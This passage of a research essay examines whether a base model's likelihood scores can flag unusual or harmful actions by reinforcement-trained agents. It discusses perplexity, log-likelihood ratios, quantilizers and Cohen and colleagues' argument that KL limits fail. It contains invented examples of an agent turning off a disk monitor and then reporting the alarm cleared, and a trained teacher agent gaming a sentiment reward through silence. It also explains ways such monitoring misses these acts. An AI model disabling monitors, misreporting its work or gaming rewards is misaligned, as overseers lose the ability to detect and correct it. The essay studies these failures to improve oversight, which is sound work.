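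The samples also have to represent the base model fairly, so the reviewer should turn off any settings that favour likely tokens. Those settings would remove many of the rare plans the reviewer is looking for. Base models often drift into text that isn't a plan. If only 400 of 1,000 samples are usable and none matches, the upper bound on the rate of matches among usable plans rises from 0.3 to about 0.75 percent.

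It takes less compute to list several possible plans and read off the base model's probability for each, as Shapira and colleagues did for choices in games. This brings the problem closer to Go, with its finite list of moves, but the list can change the answer. A base model that would rarely generate a plan to turn off the monitor may assign it a much higher probability when it appears as option C. The result then measures how often people would pick the idea from a list rather than how often they would think of it themselves.

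### Tokens, actions, steps and trajectories

An agent makes a sequence of decisions, so the reviewer also has to choose how much of it to score at once. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this sequence is structured. At each turn, the agent has a history containing the task, its earlier actions and the observations that followed them. It produces an action, such as a terminal command, and the environment returns a new observation. Here, a step is everything the agent writes in one turn, including any reasoning before the action, and a trajectory is the full sequence of steps and observations.

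Averaging surprisal over many tokens can obscure a single very unlikely one. Suppose a trajectory has 1,000 tokens, of which 999 have a surprisal of 0.5 nats each and one has a surprisal of 20 nats, a probability of about one in 500 million. The trajectory's perplexity is 1.68, compared with 1.65 if that token had also had a surprisal of 0.5 nats. The table shows the same token in units of different sizes, assuming an expected surprisal of 0.5 nats per token with a standard deviation of 1 nat.

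| Unit | Tokens | Total surprisal (nats) | Perplexity | Standard deviations above expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 20 | 485 million | 19.5 |
| Action | 10 | 24.5 | 11.6 | 6.2 |
| Step | 100 | 69.5 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Trajectory | 1,000 | 519.5 | 1.68 | 0.6 |

The token adds the same extra 19.5 nats to the total in every row, but the usual variation in the total grows with the square root of the length. The token is therefore easy to spot when the action is scored alone, but over the whole trajectory its effect is well within the normal range, even for a score that corrects for entropy.

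Scoring single tokens has the opposite problem, because even ordinary texts contain some unlikely tokens. Longer texts contain more of them, so the maximum surprisal tends to rise with length. A reviewer should therefore compare a plan's maximum with the maximum in human plans of similar length. A single token also rarely expresses a complete decision, since it could be, for example, the first half of a file name.

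Other deviations are visible only over many steps. Suppose each of 50 steps is half as likely as a normal step at that point. Each adds only 1 bit of surprisal, too little to notice, but together they make the trajectory 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times less likely than usual. If the surprisal of a single step has a standard deviation of 3 bits, each step is a third of a standard deviation above expectation, and the total for 50 independent steps is 2.4 standard deviations above. The excess grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random variation grows only with its square root, so after 200 such steps the total would be 4.7 standard deviations above expectation. Zhu and colleagues report a related pattern in trained agents, whose individual actions looked plausible under the base model while the complete trajectories did not.

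A small habit of wording can add up in the same way. If an agent starts every step with a slightly unusual phrase that adds 1 bit, the phrase adds 50 bits over 50 steps, as much as 50 slightly unusual decisions that add 1 bit each. The effect is usually smaller, because a reference model that can see the earlier steps soon assigns the phrase a higher probability. Scoring only the actions also removes much of this effect, though agents also have habits in how they write commands.

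The action is the best starting point for a safety review, since it is the smallest unit that changes anything outside the agent and is short enough for one odd choice to stand out. A running total of action scores over the trajectory can then catch surprisal that builds up slowly. The reviewer should also state whether an action's score is a sum or an average. Zhu and colleagues call their action score per-token, but their formula adds up the surprisals of all the action's tokens. Under that formula, a routine command with twenty file names could easily score higher than a three-word command that deletes the backups.

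### Why observations do not count towards the score

The agent doesn't choose what the server sends back. If it opens a log file, the observation may contain thousands of tokens of timestamps and error codes, and including their surprisal would make reading a log look stranger than turning off a monitor. The probability of a full trajectory separates the agent's part from the environment's:

$$P(\text{trajectory}) = \prod_{t} \underbrace{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{agent}} \; \underbrace{P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)}_{\text{environment}}$$

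Here *hₜ* is the history at step *t*, *aₜ* is the action and *oₜ₊₁* is the observation that follows. The environment's terms cancel in a log-likelihood ratio between the trained agent and its base model, because the server would respond to a command in the same way whichever model sent it. Zhu and colleagues therefore sum the ratio only over text that the agent wrote. If a reviewer instead used both language models to score the log file's tokens and included those scores, they would not cancel, because the models predict log files differently.

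Observations should stay in the reference model's context. If a disk fails halfway through a task, making an emergency copy of the data is an ordinary response, but the model would assign it a low probability without the error message. An agent can also save instructions to a file and read them back ten steps later, when they count as an observation, so the reviewer should score the file's contents when the agent writes them.

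### How earlier steps change later scores

Each action's probability depends on the history before it, so a strange decision raises the surprisal only at the step where the agent makes it. The invented figures below are for the agent that turned off the disk monitor.

| Action | Surprisal given the full history (bits) | Surprisal without the agent's earlier actions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the disk monitor | 9 | 9 |
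| Confirm that the monitor has stopped | 1 | 8 |
| Report that the alarm has cleared | 1 | 5 |
| Close the ticket | 1 | 3 |

Given the full history, the last three actions look ordinary, because an administrator who had turned off the monitor might well check that it had stopped. A reviewer who examined one of the four actions at random would miss the odd one three times out of four, or 49 times out of 50 in a trajectory of 50 actions.

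The first step can also make later steps like it look ordinary. After ten reckless commands, a base model will tend to rate an eleventh as likely, because a person who had worked that way would probably continue. Chess models that predict human moves can use a player's recent moves for the same reason. Monroe and colleagues point out that players form plans, and that their earlier choices may help predict later ones.

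Removing the agent's earlier actions from the context, as in the right-hand column, makes the later steps look strange again, but it also counts the same decision several times, so the four surprisals add up to 25 bits instead of 12. Sensible follow-ups, such as restarting a service that the agent had stopped for maintenance, would also look unexplained. The total for the trajectory should therefore use the full history. The score without earlier actions can still help the reviewer trace a suspicious result back to the decision that caused it. Listing the highest-scoring actions in each trajectory also keeps an early decision from being overlooked among the ordinary steps that follow.

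A fairer way to compare an agent with its base model is to give both the same history and compare their next actions. Zhu and colleagues did this to compare the quality of single actions, sampling 16 from each model at every chosen point. They took the points equally from both models' trajectories, so that neither had the advantage of working only from its own earlier steps. This comparison isolates one decision, but it cannot show whether people would have reached that point at all. For example, few people have written about what to do on a full server whose monitor has been turned off to silence an alarm, so the base model's probabilities there depend on much less human evidence than they did before the first command.

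## How reinforcement-trained outputs score under their base model

Scoring an agent's plans with its base model helps a reviewer only if the strange plans the agent has learned are unlikely under that model. Researchers have measured how base models score reinforcement-trained outputs mostly on mathematics problems, where the trained models' solutions tend to be at least as likely under the base model as the base model's own. More recent research covers agents that work in a terminal, and the results depend on whether the score covers single actions or whole trajectories and whether it uses one model or two.

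### Perplexity of solutions to mathematics problems

Yue and colleagues picked two problems at random from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba, and a version of it trained with RLVR each generated 16 solutions to each problem. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 generated 8 more. The base model's perplexities on the trained model's solutions closely matched the lower part of the range for its own solutions.

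They inferred that the base model was highly likely to generate the trained model's solutions, and concluded that RLVR finds no new reasoning paths. Most of the support for that conclusion comes from another measurement, pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful solutions to the 25 school-level problems that it found hardest but still solved, and 24 of those problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning.

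The perplexity test is weaker evidence. It covered two problems, and a low perplexity shows only that a solution's tokens were easy to predict on average. Any particular solution is still improbable. One of 500 tokens with a mean surprisal of 0.3 nats has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁵. Solutions with perplexities at the bottom of the base model's range are also less typical of it than those in the middle, much as 100 heads in 100 flips is less typical than 90 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

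Wordiness could also explain the low perplexity. A trained model that restates the question or repeats its calculations adds many tokens with almost no surprisal. These can keep the average low even when the output includes a decisive step that the base model would almost never take. In the invented example below, that step has a surprisal of 12 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 160,000. The other tokens of the argument have 0.5 nats each, and the tokens of the restatement have 0.02 nats each.

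| Solution | Tokens | Total surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's solution | 200 | 100 | 1.65 |
| Trained model's solution, with the strange step | 200 | 111.5 | 1.75 |
| The same, plus 200 tokens of restatement | 400 | 115.5 | 1.33 |

The longest solution has the lowest perplexity, even though it has the highest total surprisal and still contains the strange step. Low perplexity over a whole solution therefore doesn't rule out a strange step, so testing the objection requires comparing individual tokens.

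### Positions where the trained model differs

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with RLVR, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL's training was tightly constrained. DAPO's had no KL penalty and allowed larger increases in a token's probability at each update.

They took solutions that a trained model had written to AIME problems, gave both models the same preceding text at every position, and compared their probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

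$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{trained}} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{base}} + p_{\text{trained}})$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and never exceeds 0.69 nats. Meng and colleagues treated values above 0.1 as high. For example, if the base model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 75 and 25 percent and the trained model reverses them, the divergence is 0.13.

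Training changed almost nothing at most positions. The divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. It was higher on average at the start of a solution, where the solution's approach is set, and rose slightly near the end, where the model formats the answer and stops. Meng and colleagues found many more changed positions in a version of the same model trained to imitate example solutions, so this pattern is not common to all fine-tuning.

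Even where the divergence was high, the trained model usually chose tokens that were already plausible under the base model. Its most probable token was among the base model's top three in more than 80 percent of these cases for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of DAPO's most probable tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1 percent, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. DAPO changed some predictions where the base model's entropy was low, whereas SimpleRL mostly changed those where it was high.

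These results support part of the wordiness objection. The base model would probably have written most of the tokens in a trained model's solution anyway, so the average reveals little about the few that differ. But those few are rarely very surprising to the base model. Even for DAPO, fewer than 1 percent of positions had both a high divergence and a base probability below 1 percent for the trained model's most likely token. The base model's own samples also contain tokens this improbable, so searching for the most surprising tokens would not necessarily find the ones that training introduced.

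One reservation is that both models saw the trained model's earlier text, which can make the later steps of an unusual approach look ordinary.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the few changed positions matter. They had one model write a solution while the other supplied selected tokens:

1. At each position, compute the JS divergence between the two models' predictions.
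2. If it exceeds a threshold, take the next token from the second model. Otherwise, take it from the first.
3. After a set number of substitutions, let the first model finish alone.
4. Repeat with a larger number of substitutions and measure how accuracy changes.

The table gives the average number of tokens per solution that had to change before the first model's accuracy roughly reached the second's. The counts exclude substitutions in which both models chose the same token.

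| Main writer | Source of substituted tokens | AIME year | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base | SimpleRL | 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| Base | DAPO | 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base | DAPO | 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% | over 33% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 2024 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
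| SimpleRL | Base | 2025 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | below 4% |
| DAPO | Base | 2024 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| DAPO | Base | 2025 | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% | below 4.5% |

Changing 38 tokens in a solution of about a thousand tripled the base model's accuracy. On the 2025 problems, 13 tokens from SimpleRL made the base model slightly more accurate than SimpleRL. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of substitutions grew, and even the first few had a measurable effect, because the model generating the rest of the solution continued from the substituted tokens.

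The substituted tokens were generally plausible and often meant the same thing to a human reader as the tokens they replaced. A token can therefore determine whether a solution succeeds without expressing an unusual idea, and a reviewer who found and read the 38 tokens might notice nothing strange.

The base model's average surprisal would not reveal them either. If each of the 38 tokens were 0.5 bits more surprising than expected at its position, together they would add 19 bits. If a single token's surprisal has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, the total for a thousand tokens has a standard deviation of about 47 bits. The change that tripled accuracy would then move the typicality score by only 0.4 standard deviations.

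### Why training favours likely solutions

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tracked perplexity during RLVR, using small open models and problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. As training went on, the model's new solutions became more likely under the base model, while the base model's original solutions, including the correct ones, became less likely under the trained model. Training concentrated probability on a few solutions that the base model already favoured.

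This happens because a model trained this way learns only from the solutions it samples. In the earlier example of a plan that the base model produces once in a thousand attempts, the best possible trained model would produce it 96 percent of the time. Actual training may never reach that rate. With 16 attempts per round, the plan appears in only about one round in 63. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the round under common algorithms. If a more likely plan succeeds, training reinforces that one and leaves less probability for the rare plan.

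Nguyen and colleagues found that training updates on one batch of problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to problems outside that batch. In 10 of 12 comparisons across four benchmarks, the trained model solved a smaller share of problems than its starting model when both were given many attempts.

Solutions with high likelihood under the base model did not always use the better method. The Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in prose. Prose had succeeded more often on the training problems, so it gradually replaced code during reinforcement training. On Minerva, however, code had been more accurate at the start, and accuracy fell on the problems suited to code. A reviewer who looked only for solutions unlikely under the base model would probably not have questioned the switch.

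Although training tends to favor likely solutions, it can also find unlikely ones. A developer who runs enough rounds will sample some rare plans, and each success makes the next one more likely. The training method also matters. Algorithms like those in these studies stop encouraging an increase in a token's probability beyond a set factor per update. To go from 1 percent to 50 percent, a token would need about 22 increases by a factor of 1.2, or about 16 by a factor of 1.28. When Meng and colleagues compared these two settings on a smaller model, the higher one more often promoted tokens that had been very unlikely under the base model.

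Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, tried to make training explore rarer solutions without dropping the KL penalty. They multiply the reference model's probabilities by a guide function *q*, which changes the best possible trained model to:

$$P_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto q(x,y)\, P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

One version of *q* favours tokens with high surprisal, and another, the branch version, favours tokens at positions with high entropy, where several continuations are plausible. First-attempt accuracy, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, was 26.6 percent with standard training, 25.2 percent with the surprisal version and 28.4 percent with the branch version. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they fit Lee and colleagues' explanation that surprisal mostly picks up rare wording, such as uncommon ways of writing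 numbers, while entropy better indicates a choice between approaches.

The branch version changed how the model reasoned. Lee and colleagues used keywords to identify proofs by contradiction among correct solutions to AIME problems. Such proofs made up 0.7 percent of correct solutions before reinforcement learning, 0.8 percent after standard training and 3.3 percent after training with the branch version. A frequency of 0.7 percent corresponds to about 7 bits of surprisal for the choice of approach, even though proof by contradiction is a legitimate method. These figures are approximate because keyword searches can miscount.

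Training that encourages exploration should produce more outputs, both good and bad, that are unlikely under the base model. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the developer trained an agent before deciding what an ordinary score for one of its outputs implies.

### The likelihood of an agent's actions

In the mathematics studies, the model gives a single response with no outside feedback. Zhu and colleagues studied agents that act over many turns, which is closer to the reviewer's situation. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then scored trajectories from Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic command-line tasks, with up to 50 turns per task.

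They call the model before this training the base model, but it may already have had instruction tuning. They name it as Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, without the "-Base" suffix that Meng and colleagues use for the base version of the larger model. In another experiment, the base model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. "Starting model" is therefore a safer term. If the starting model had already been tuned, the results isolate the effect of the last stage of training and do not show how unusual the agent's behaviour would be for a person.

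Under the starting model, the trained agent's actions had a mean NLL of 12.20 nats, compared with 10.25 nats for the starting model's own actions. The two distributions overlapped substantially. The NLL values must be totals for each action, despite the paper's "per-token" label. An average of 10.25 nats per token would mean that the starting model predicted each token of its own commands no better than a random guess among about 28,000 tokens.

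The difference of 1.95 nats means that the trained agent's actions were, on geometric average, about a seventh as likely under the starting model as that model's own actions. The gap may come from the trained agent writing longer commands rather than making different decisions. A reviewer looking at a single action would struggle to tell which agent had produced it.

### The likelihood ratio of whole trajectories

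For complete trajectories, Zhu and colleagues used the log-likelihood ratio between the trained model and the starting model:

$$\text{LLR} = \sum_t \big[\log \pi_{\text{trained}}(r_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{start}}(r_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

Here *hₜ* is the history at turn *t*, and *rₜ* is everything the agent wrote in that turn, including its reasoning. The ratio reached about 228 nats for the trained agent's successful trajectories and 26 nats for the starting model's. They therefore argue that the trained agent's individual actions were plausible under the starting model but its complete trajectories were not.

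That may be true, but besides covering different lengths of text, the action NLL uses one model and counts only the action, while the ratio uses two models and also counts the reasoning, which can contain far more tokens than the command that follows. A high ratio also doesn't by itself imply a low likelihood under the starting model. The surprisals below are invented to match the reported ratios.

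| Trajectory written by | Surprisal under the starting model (nats) | Surprisal under the trained model (nats) | Log-likelihood ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 300 | 72 | 228 |
| Starting model | 300 | 274 | 26 |

In this example, the two trajectories are equally likely under the starting model, so a typicality score that used only that model could treat them alike. The ratios differ because the trained model assigns much higher probability to its own trajectory. A reviewer would need that trajectory's total surprisal under the starting model and the entropy along the trajectory to tell whether it is atypical, and neither the action NLL nor the ratio provides these.

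The ratio of 26 nats for the starting model is also odd. Text sampled from a model without adjustment is, on average, at least as likely under that model as under any other, so the starting model's trajectories should have an average ratio of zero or less. Counting only successes can raise the average, but not by much. If the starting model completed a task once in a thousand attempts and the trained agent always succeeded, the average ratio for the starting model's successes could be at most about 7 nats.

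The sampling settings are a more likely explanation. Zhu and colleagues ran their evaluations with settings that favour likely tokens, and a trained model that has become more confident tends to give those tokens even higher probabilities. Part of the trained agent's 228 nats probably also comes from this greater confidence rather than from a different strategy.

Differences in length explain little of the gap. Zhu and colleagues paired trajectories from the two models that attempted the same task and differed in length by no more than 10 percent. Across 193 pairs on Terminal-Bench, the trained agent's ratio was still 185.9 nats higher on average. On BFCL, a benchmark for calling software tools, the average difference was 805.8 nats across 283 pairs. Both 95 percent confidence intervals excluded zero.

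A difference of 185.9 nats can be hard to see in perplexity when it is spread over many tokens. If the agent wrote 10,000 tokens in a trajectory, the difference would be less than 0.02 nats per token, or about 2 percent in perplexity. It shows up in the ratio because the small differences add up, while much of the ordinary variation in surprisal is common to both models and cancels out. The ratio is therefore a sensitive test of whether training changed an agent's behaviour, but, as with perplexity differencing, the change need not be unusual for people.

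The KL penalty did not prevent the difference. Zhu and colleagues trained with a coefficient of 0.001, so by the usual formula a ratio of 228 nats gives a penalty of only 0.23, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task.

### What the trained agents did differently

Zhu and colleagues compared the quality of the two models' next actions from the same history. The trained agent's action was better only 46.8 percent of the time in a coding task and 42.8 percent of the time in FrozenLake, a simple navigation game. The trained agent completed more tasks overall, but it was no better at choosing the next step.

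The trained agent's advantage appeared after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues introduced an error just before the comparison, the trained agent's next actions were better 67.3 percent of the time in the coding task and 65.7 percent in the game. It completed the coding task from those faulty positions 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.9 percent for the starting model. In one BFCL example, a tool rejected a call because of an unsupported argument, and the trained agent removed the argument instead of repeating the error.

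A careful person would read an error message and try something else. The starting model may have had sensible habits like this but followed them less reliably, which would explain the high ratios. If so, a very high ratio for a trajectory is not evidence that its strategy is strange.

The reverse problem is more worrying for safety. An agent that relies on correcting its mistakes may be careless about making them. With only a quarter of the usual number of turns in the coding task, the 8-billion-parameter agent solved 31.5 percent of the problems within eight attempts, while its starting model solved 42.8 percent. With the full number of turns, the trained agent was ahead by 66.5 to 56.8 percent. If a task involves irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, an agent that relies on second chances could do serious damage. Scoring each action might not reveal this risk, because the trained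 agent's actions look much like the starting model's.

Zhu and colleagues report one result that points towards new abilities. Their trained agents stayed ahead of the starting models with up to 128 attempts per task, whereas the mathematics models fell behind as attempts increased. But if a starting model fails a task 128 times in a row, its success rate is probably below about 2.3 percent, not necessarily zero. The trained agent could be reaching solutions that its starting model finds once in a few hundred attempts. A developer would still call that a new ability, though a reviewer would say the solutions were only uncommon before training.

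### Larger models, looser tasks and altered reasoning

The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to larger models or longer training. DAPO was more accurate than SimpleRL, and it also changed more positions, overrode more confident predictions and promoted more tokens that had been unlikely. If that pattern continues, the most capable agents could depart further from their base models than these results suggest. But two training methods are too few to establish a trend, and these two also differed in other ways.

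How likely reinforcement-trained outputs are under the base model also depends on the training tasks. Competition mathematics problems have a single correct answer, and the methods for finding it are well documented on the web, so the solutions that earn a reward resemble text the base model has seen. Coding and terminal tasks allow more variety, but an automatic check still defines success. Real assignments often define success more loosely. For example, "Free space on the full server" leaves many ways to satisfy a weak check, including some that few people have written about. Training on such tasks could reward strategies that are much less likely under the base model.

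Reasoning could also move away from ordinary language during training. Suppose an agent learned to reason in private abbreviations but still issued conventional commands. The base model would assign the abbreviations a low likelihood, so a score for the full trajectory could rise sharply even though the actions were ordinary. Scoring reasoning and actions separately would show which had changed, but this can't be done from Zhu and colleagues' main results.

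## Why harmful behaviour can score as likely

A reviewer who passes every plan with an ordinary score assumes that a base model rarely produces harmful plans. Under strict conditions, limiting how far an agent departs from its base model limits the harm it can do, but current training doesn't meet those conditions. Some harmful acts are also common enough among people that even a perfect model of human behaviour would give them an ordinary probability.

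### What a limit on likelihood guarantees

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved such a guarantee for a kind of agent she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 0.01, each action in the top 1 percent is 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, and the quantilizer never takes any other action.

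No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, so expected harm can't grow by more than that factor either:

$$\sum_a P_{\text{agent}}(a)\,C(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P_{\text{base}}(a)\,C(a)$$

Here *C(a)* is the harm that action *a* does, which is never negative. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* treats the harm as unknown and assumes only a limit on its average under the base distribution. For example, if people doing a task cause a disaster once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 attempts.

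A developer can get the same bound by drawing 100 plans from the base model and using the one with the highest expected utility. A plan can be used only if it is among the 100, and the chance of that is at most 100 times its probability under the base model.

The guarantee is most useful against strategies that people would find bizarre. One of MIRI's examples is an AI system that lowers cancer rates by giving people a different terminal illness. If the base distribution gives that plan almost no probability, a quantilizer will almost never choose it, even if it scores highest under a badly specified goal.

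The limit has to apply to a whole episode because the factors for single steps multiply. If an agent may double the base probability of each of 20 decisions, a disaster with a base probability of one in a million could become certain. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Zhu and colleagues measured a log-likelihood ratio of about 228 nats for trained agents' successful trajectories, which corresponds to a factor of about 10⁹⁹, far too large to guarantee anything.

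A limit on KL divergence is also weaker than a limit on each action, because it restricts only an average. An agent can take a one-in-a-million action at most 2.2 percent of the time if no action may become more than *e*¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely, but about 76 percent of the time if the only limit is a KL divergence of 10 nats.

Finally, the base distribution has to be the true human one, and a base model only approximates it. Its errors may be largest where a reviewer most needs it to be accurate. If people cause the disaster once in a million attempts but the base model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, the factor of 100 allows it one time in ten.

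### Why an ideal imitator keeps harmful policies possible

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that such errors would remain even in an ideal imitator of people, because pretraining reduces the KL divergence of human text from the model, which doesn't limit the divergence of an agent from humans. Suppose people never delete the backups and the imitator gives deletion a probability of 1 percent. The divergence of people from the imitator is then only 0.0145 bits. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people.

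Their ideal imitator assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the human actions seen so far. Each program's starting weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The imitator then shifts weight towards programs that predicted the actions well, and its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This is a version of Solomonoff induction, an idealised mathematical method of prediction that no real computer can carry out.

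Past actions show what people do in familiar situations. When something happens for the first time, programs that have made the same predictions until then can make different ones, and no past action shows which is right. The imitator has to leave some probability on each program, and more on the shorter ones. One fairly short program imitates people until the new event and then maximizes reward. People might never behave that way, but the imitator has no evidence to rule it out. An agent trained for reward can adopt this policy with little KL divergence from the imitator, because the imitator already gave it some probability.

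The argument matters for safety only if policies with nearly the highest possible reward are dangerous. They would not be if the reward captured everything people wanted, but Cohen and colleagues consider a capable agent that can secure maximal reward permanently only by taking control of how people assign it.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns an event *E* that occurs for the first time after a history *h*. Let *U* be the agent's utility function, such as its total reward, and let *v* be any target below the best expected utility available. Then some policy π has an expected utility above *v* and satisfies the following bound, in bits:

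$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \;<\; K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d$$

ξ is the imitator, and *K* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes it. The policy search uses the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history, and the third term covers this number. The constant *d* covers the code for the search. The divergence counts everything the agent does from the event to the end of its life, whatever it observes.

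The proof builds the dangerous policy into the imitator:

1. Take any program that the imitator considers. Write a modified copy that behaves identically until *E* happens, then searches for a policy with an expected utility above *v* and follows it.
2. The modification adds at most Δ bits of code, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound. The copy's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
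3. Until *E* happens, both programs make the same predictions, so the evidence cannot change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has such a copy, so when *E* happens, the copies together hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log-likelihood ratio never exceeds Δ bits.

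The last step holds for every sequence of actions, so even a quantilizer's stricter limit would allow the policy if 1/*q* were at least 2^Δ. The step also shows why a typicality score could fail to flag the policy. Suppose Δ is 50 bits and the policy is deterministic. Everything the agent does afterwards then has a total surprisal of at most 50 bits under the imitator, which averages to at most 0.005 bits per token over 10,000 tokens. The imitator soon assigns high probability to the new behaviour, much as a language model does to the next repetition in a loop.

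The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events unprecedented, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows extraordinarily slowly, because very distant moments, such as step number 10¹⁰⁰, can have short descriptions. An agent could imitate people until such a moment without using any of its KL allowance, then use all of it.

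Limiting total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the trained model's action probabilities and the base model's, works worse than limiting KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected utility, even if the base model perfectly copies a trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action that was impossible under the base model.

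### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open base model. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's replies and a reinforcement-trained agent wrote the teacher's lines. After each reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student sounded, as rated by a separate sentiment model. Each transcript ended at 256 tokens.

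The researchers limited each agent's KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole transcript to a budget of either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, then discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to earn much less reward.

The agents learned that silence increased their total reward. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and empty turns used so few tokens that many fitted into one transcript. With 20 nats, the agent settled into mutual silence and also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it did not have enough to change the spacing, and it brought about silence less consistently. Both agents used most of their nats in the first few turns. After that, silence used few nats because Mixtral assigned it a high probability given the earlier turns.

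GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the agent with the smaller budget or with no training.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

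Doubling the transcript to 512 tokens while keeping the total budget the same halved the divergence allowed per token. Yet silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with a budget of 20. A developer who reported only the average divergence per token would have concluded that the longer conversations were closer to normal.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does only once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student in distress. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of real people than from the base model's imitation of them, as the theory predicts. They did not count real conversations, so this conclusion rests on their judgement.

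The experiment also did not show that high-reward policies are simple in general, which is a step in the argument. It showed only that silence, a simple policy, can be harmful, and the harm was slight, since the teacher would probably just seem condescending.

### How closely real networks resemble the ideal

Pretraining optimizes the objective that a Bayesian imitator would use, although a language model is not explicitly one. Cohen and colleagues cite OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. They accept that this is not certain, and describe current models and training as too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

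The size of the bound is another reason for caution. They call the constant *d* small, but code for a search through policies could easily take more than 125 characters, which is 1,000 bits or 693 nats. That would far exceed the budgets in the experiment. The small number of nats needed for silence suggests that a dangerous policy may also need far fewer than the bound, but the theorem doesn't establish that. It proves that an ideal imitator would not be safe to rely on, but doesn't determine how much probability a particular network gives to a particular harmful plan.

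### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the averaged prediction with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator requests help from a person. In the invented example below, two models are equally plausible.

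| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the old logs | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Turn off the disk monitor | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.10 |

If the set of models includes the true model of the human, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. An agent within a KL budget of this imitator is therefore within the same budget of the human. If the membership rule is inclusive enough, the true model stays in the set with high probability. The imitator also requests help less and less often, since the cubes of its request probabilities have a finite sum over unlimited time.

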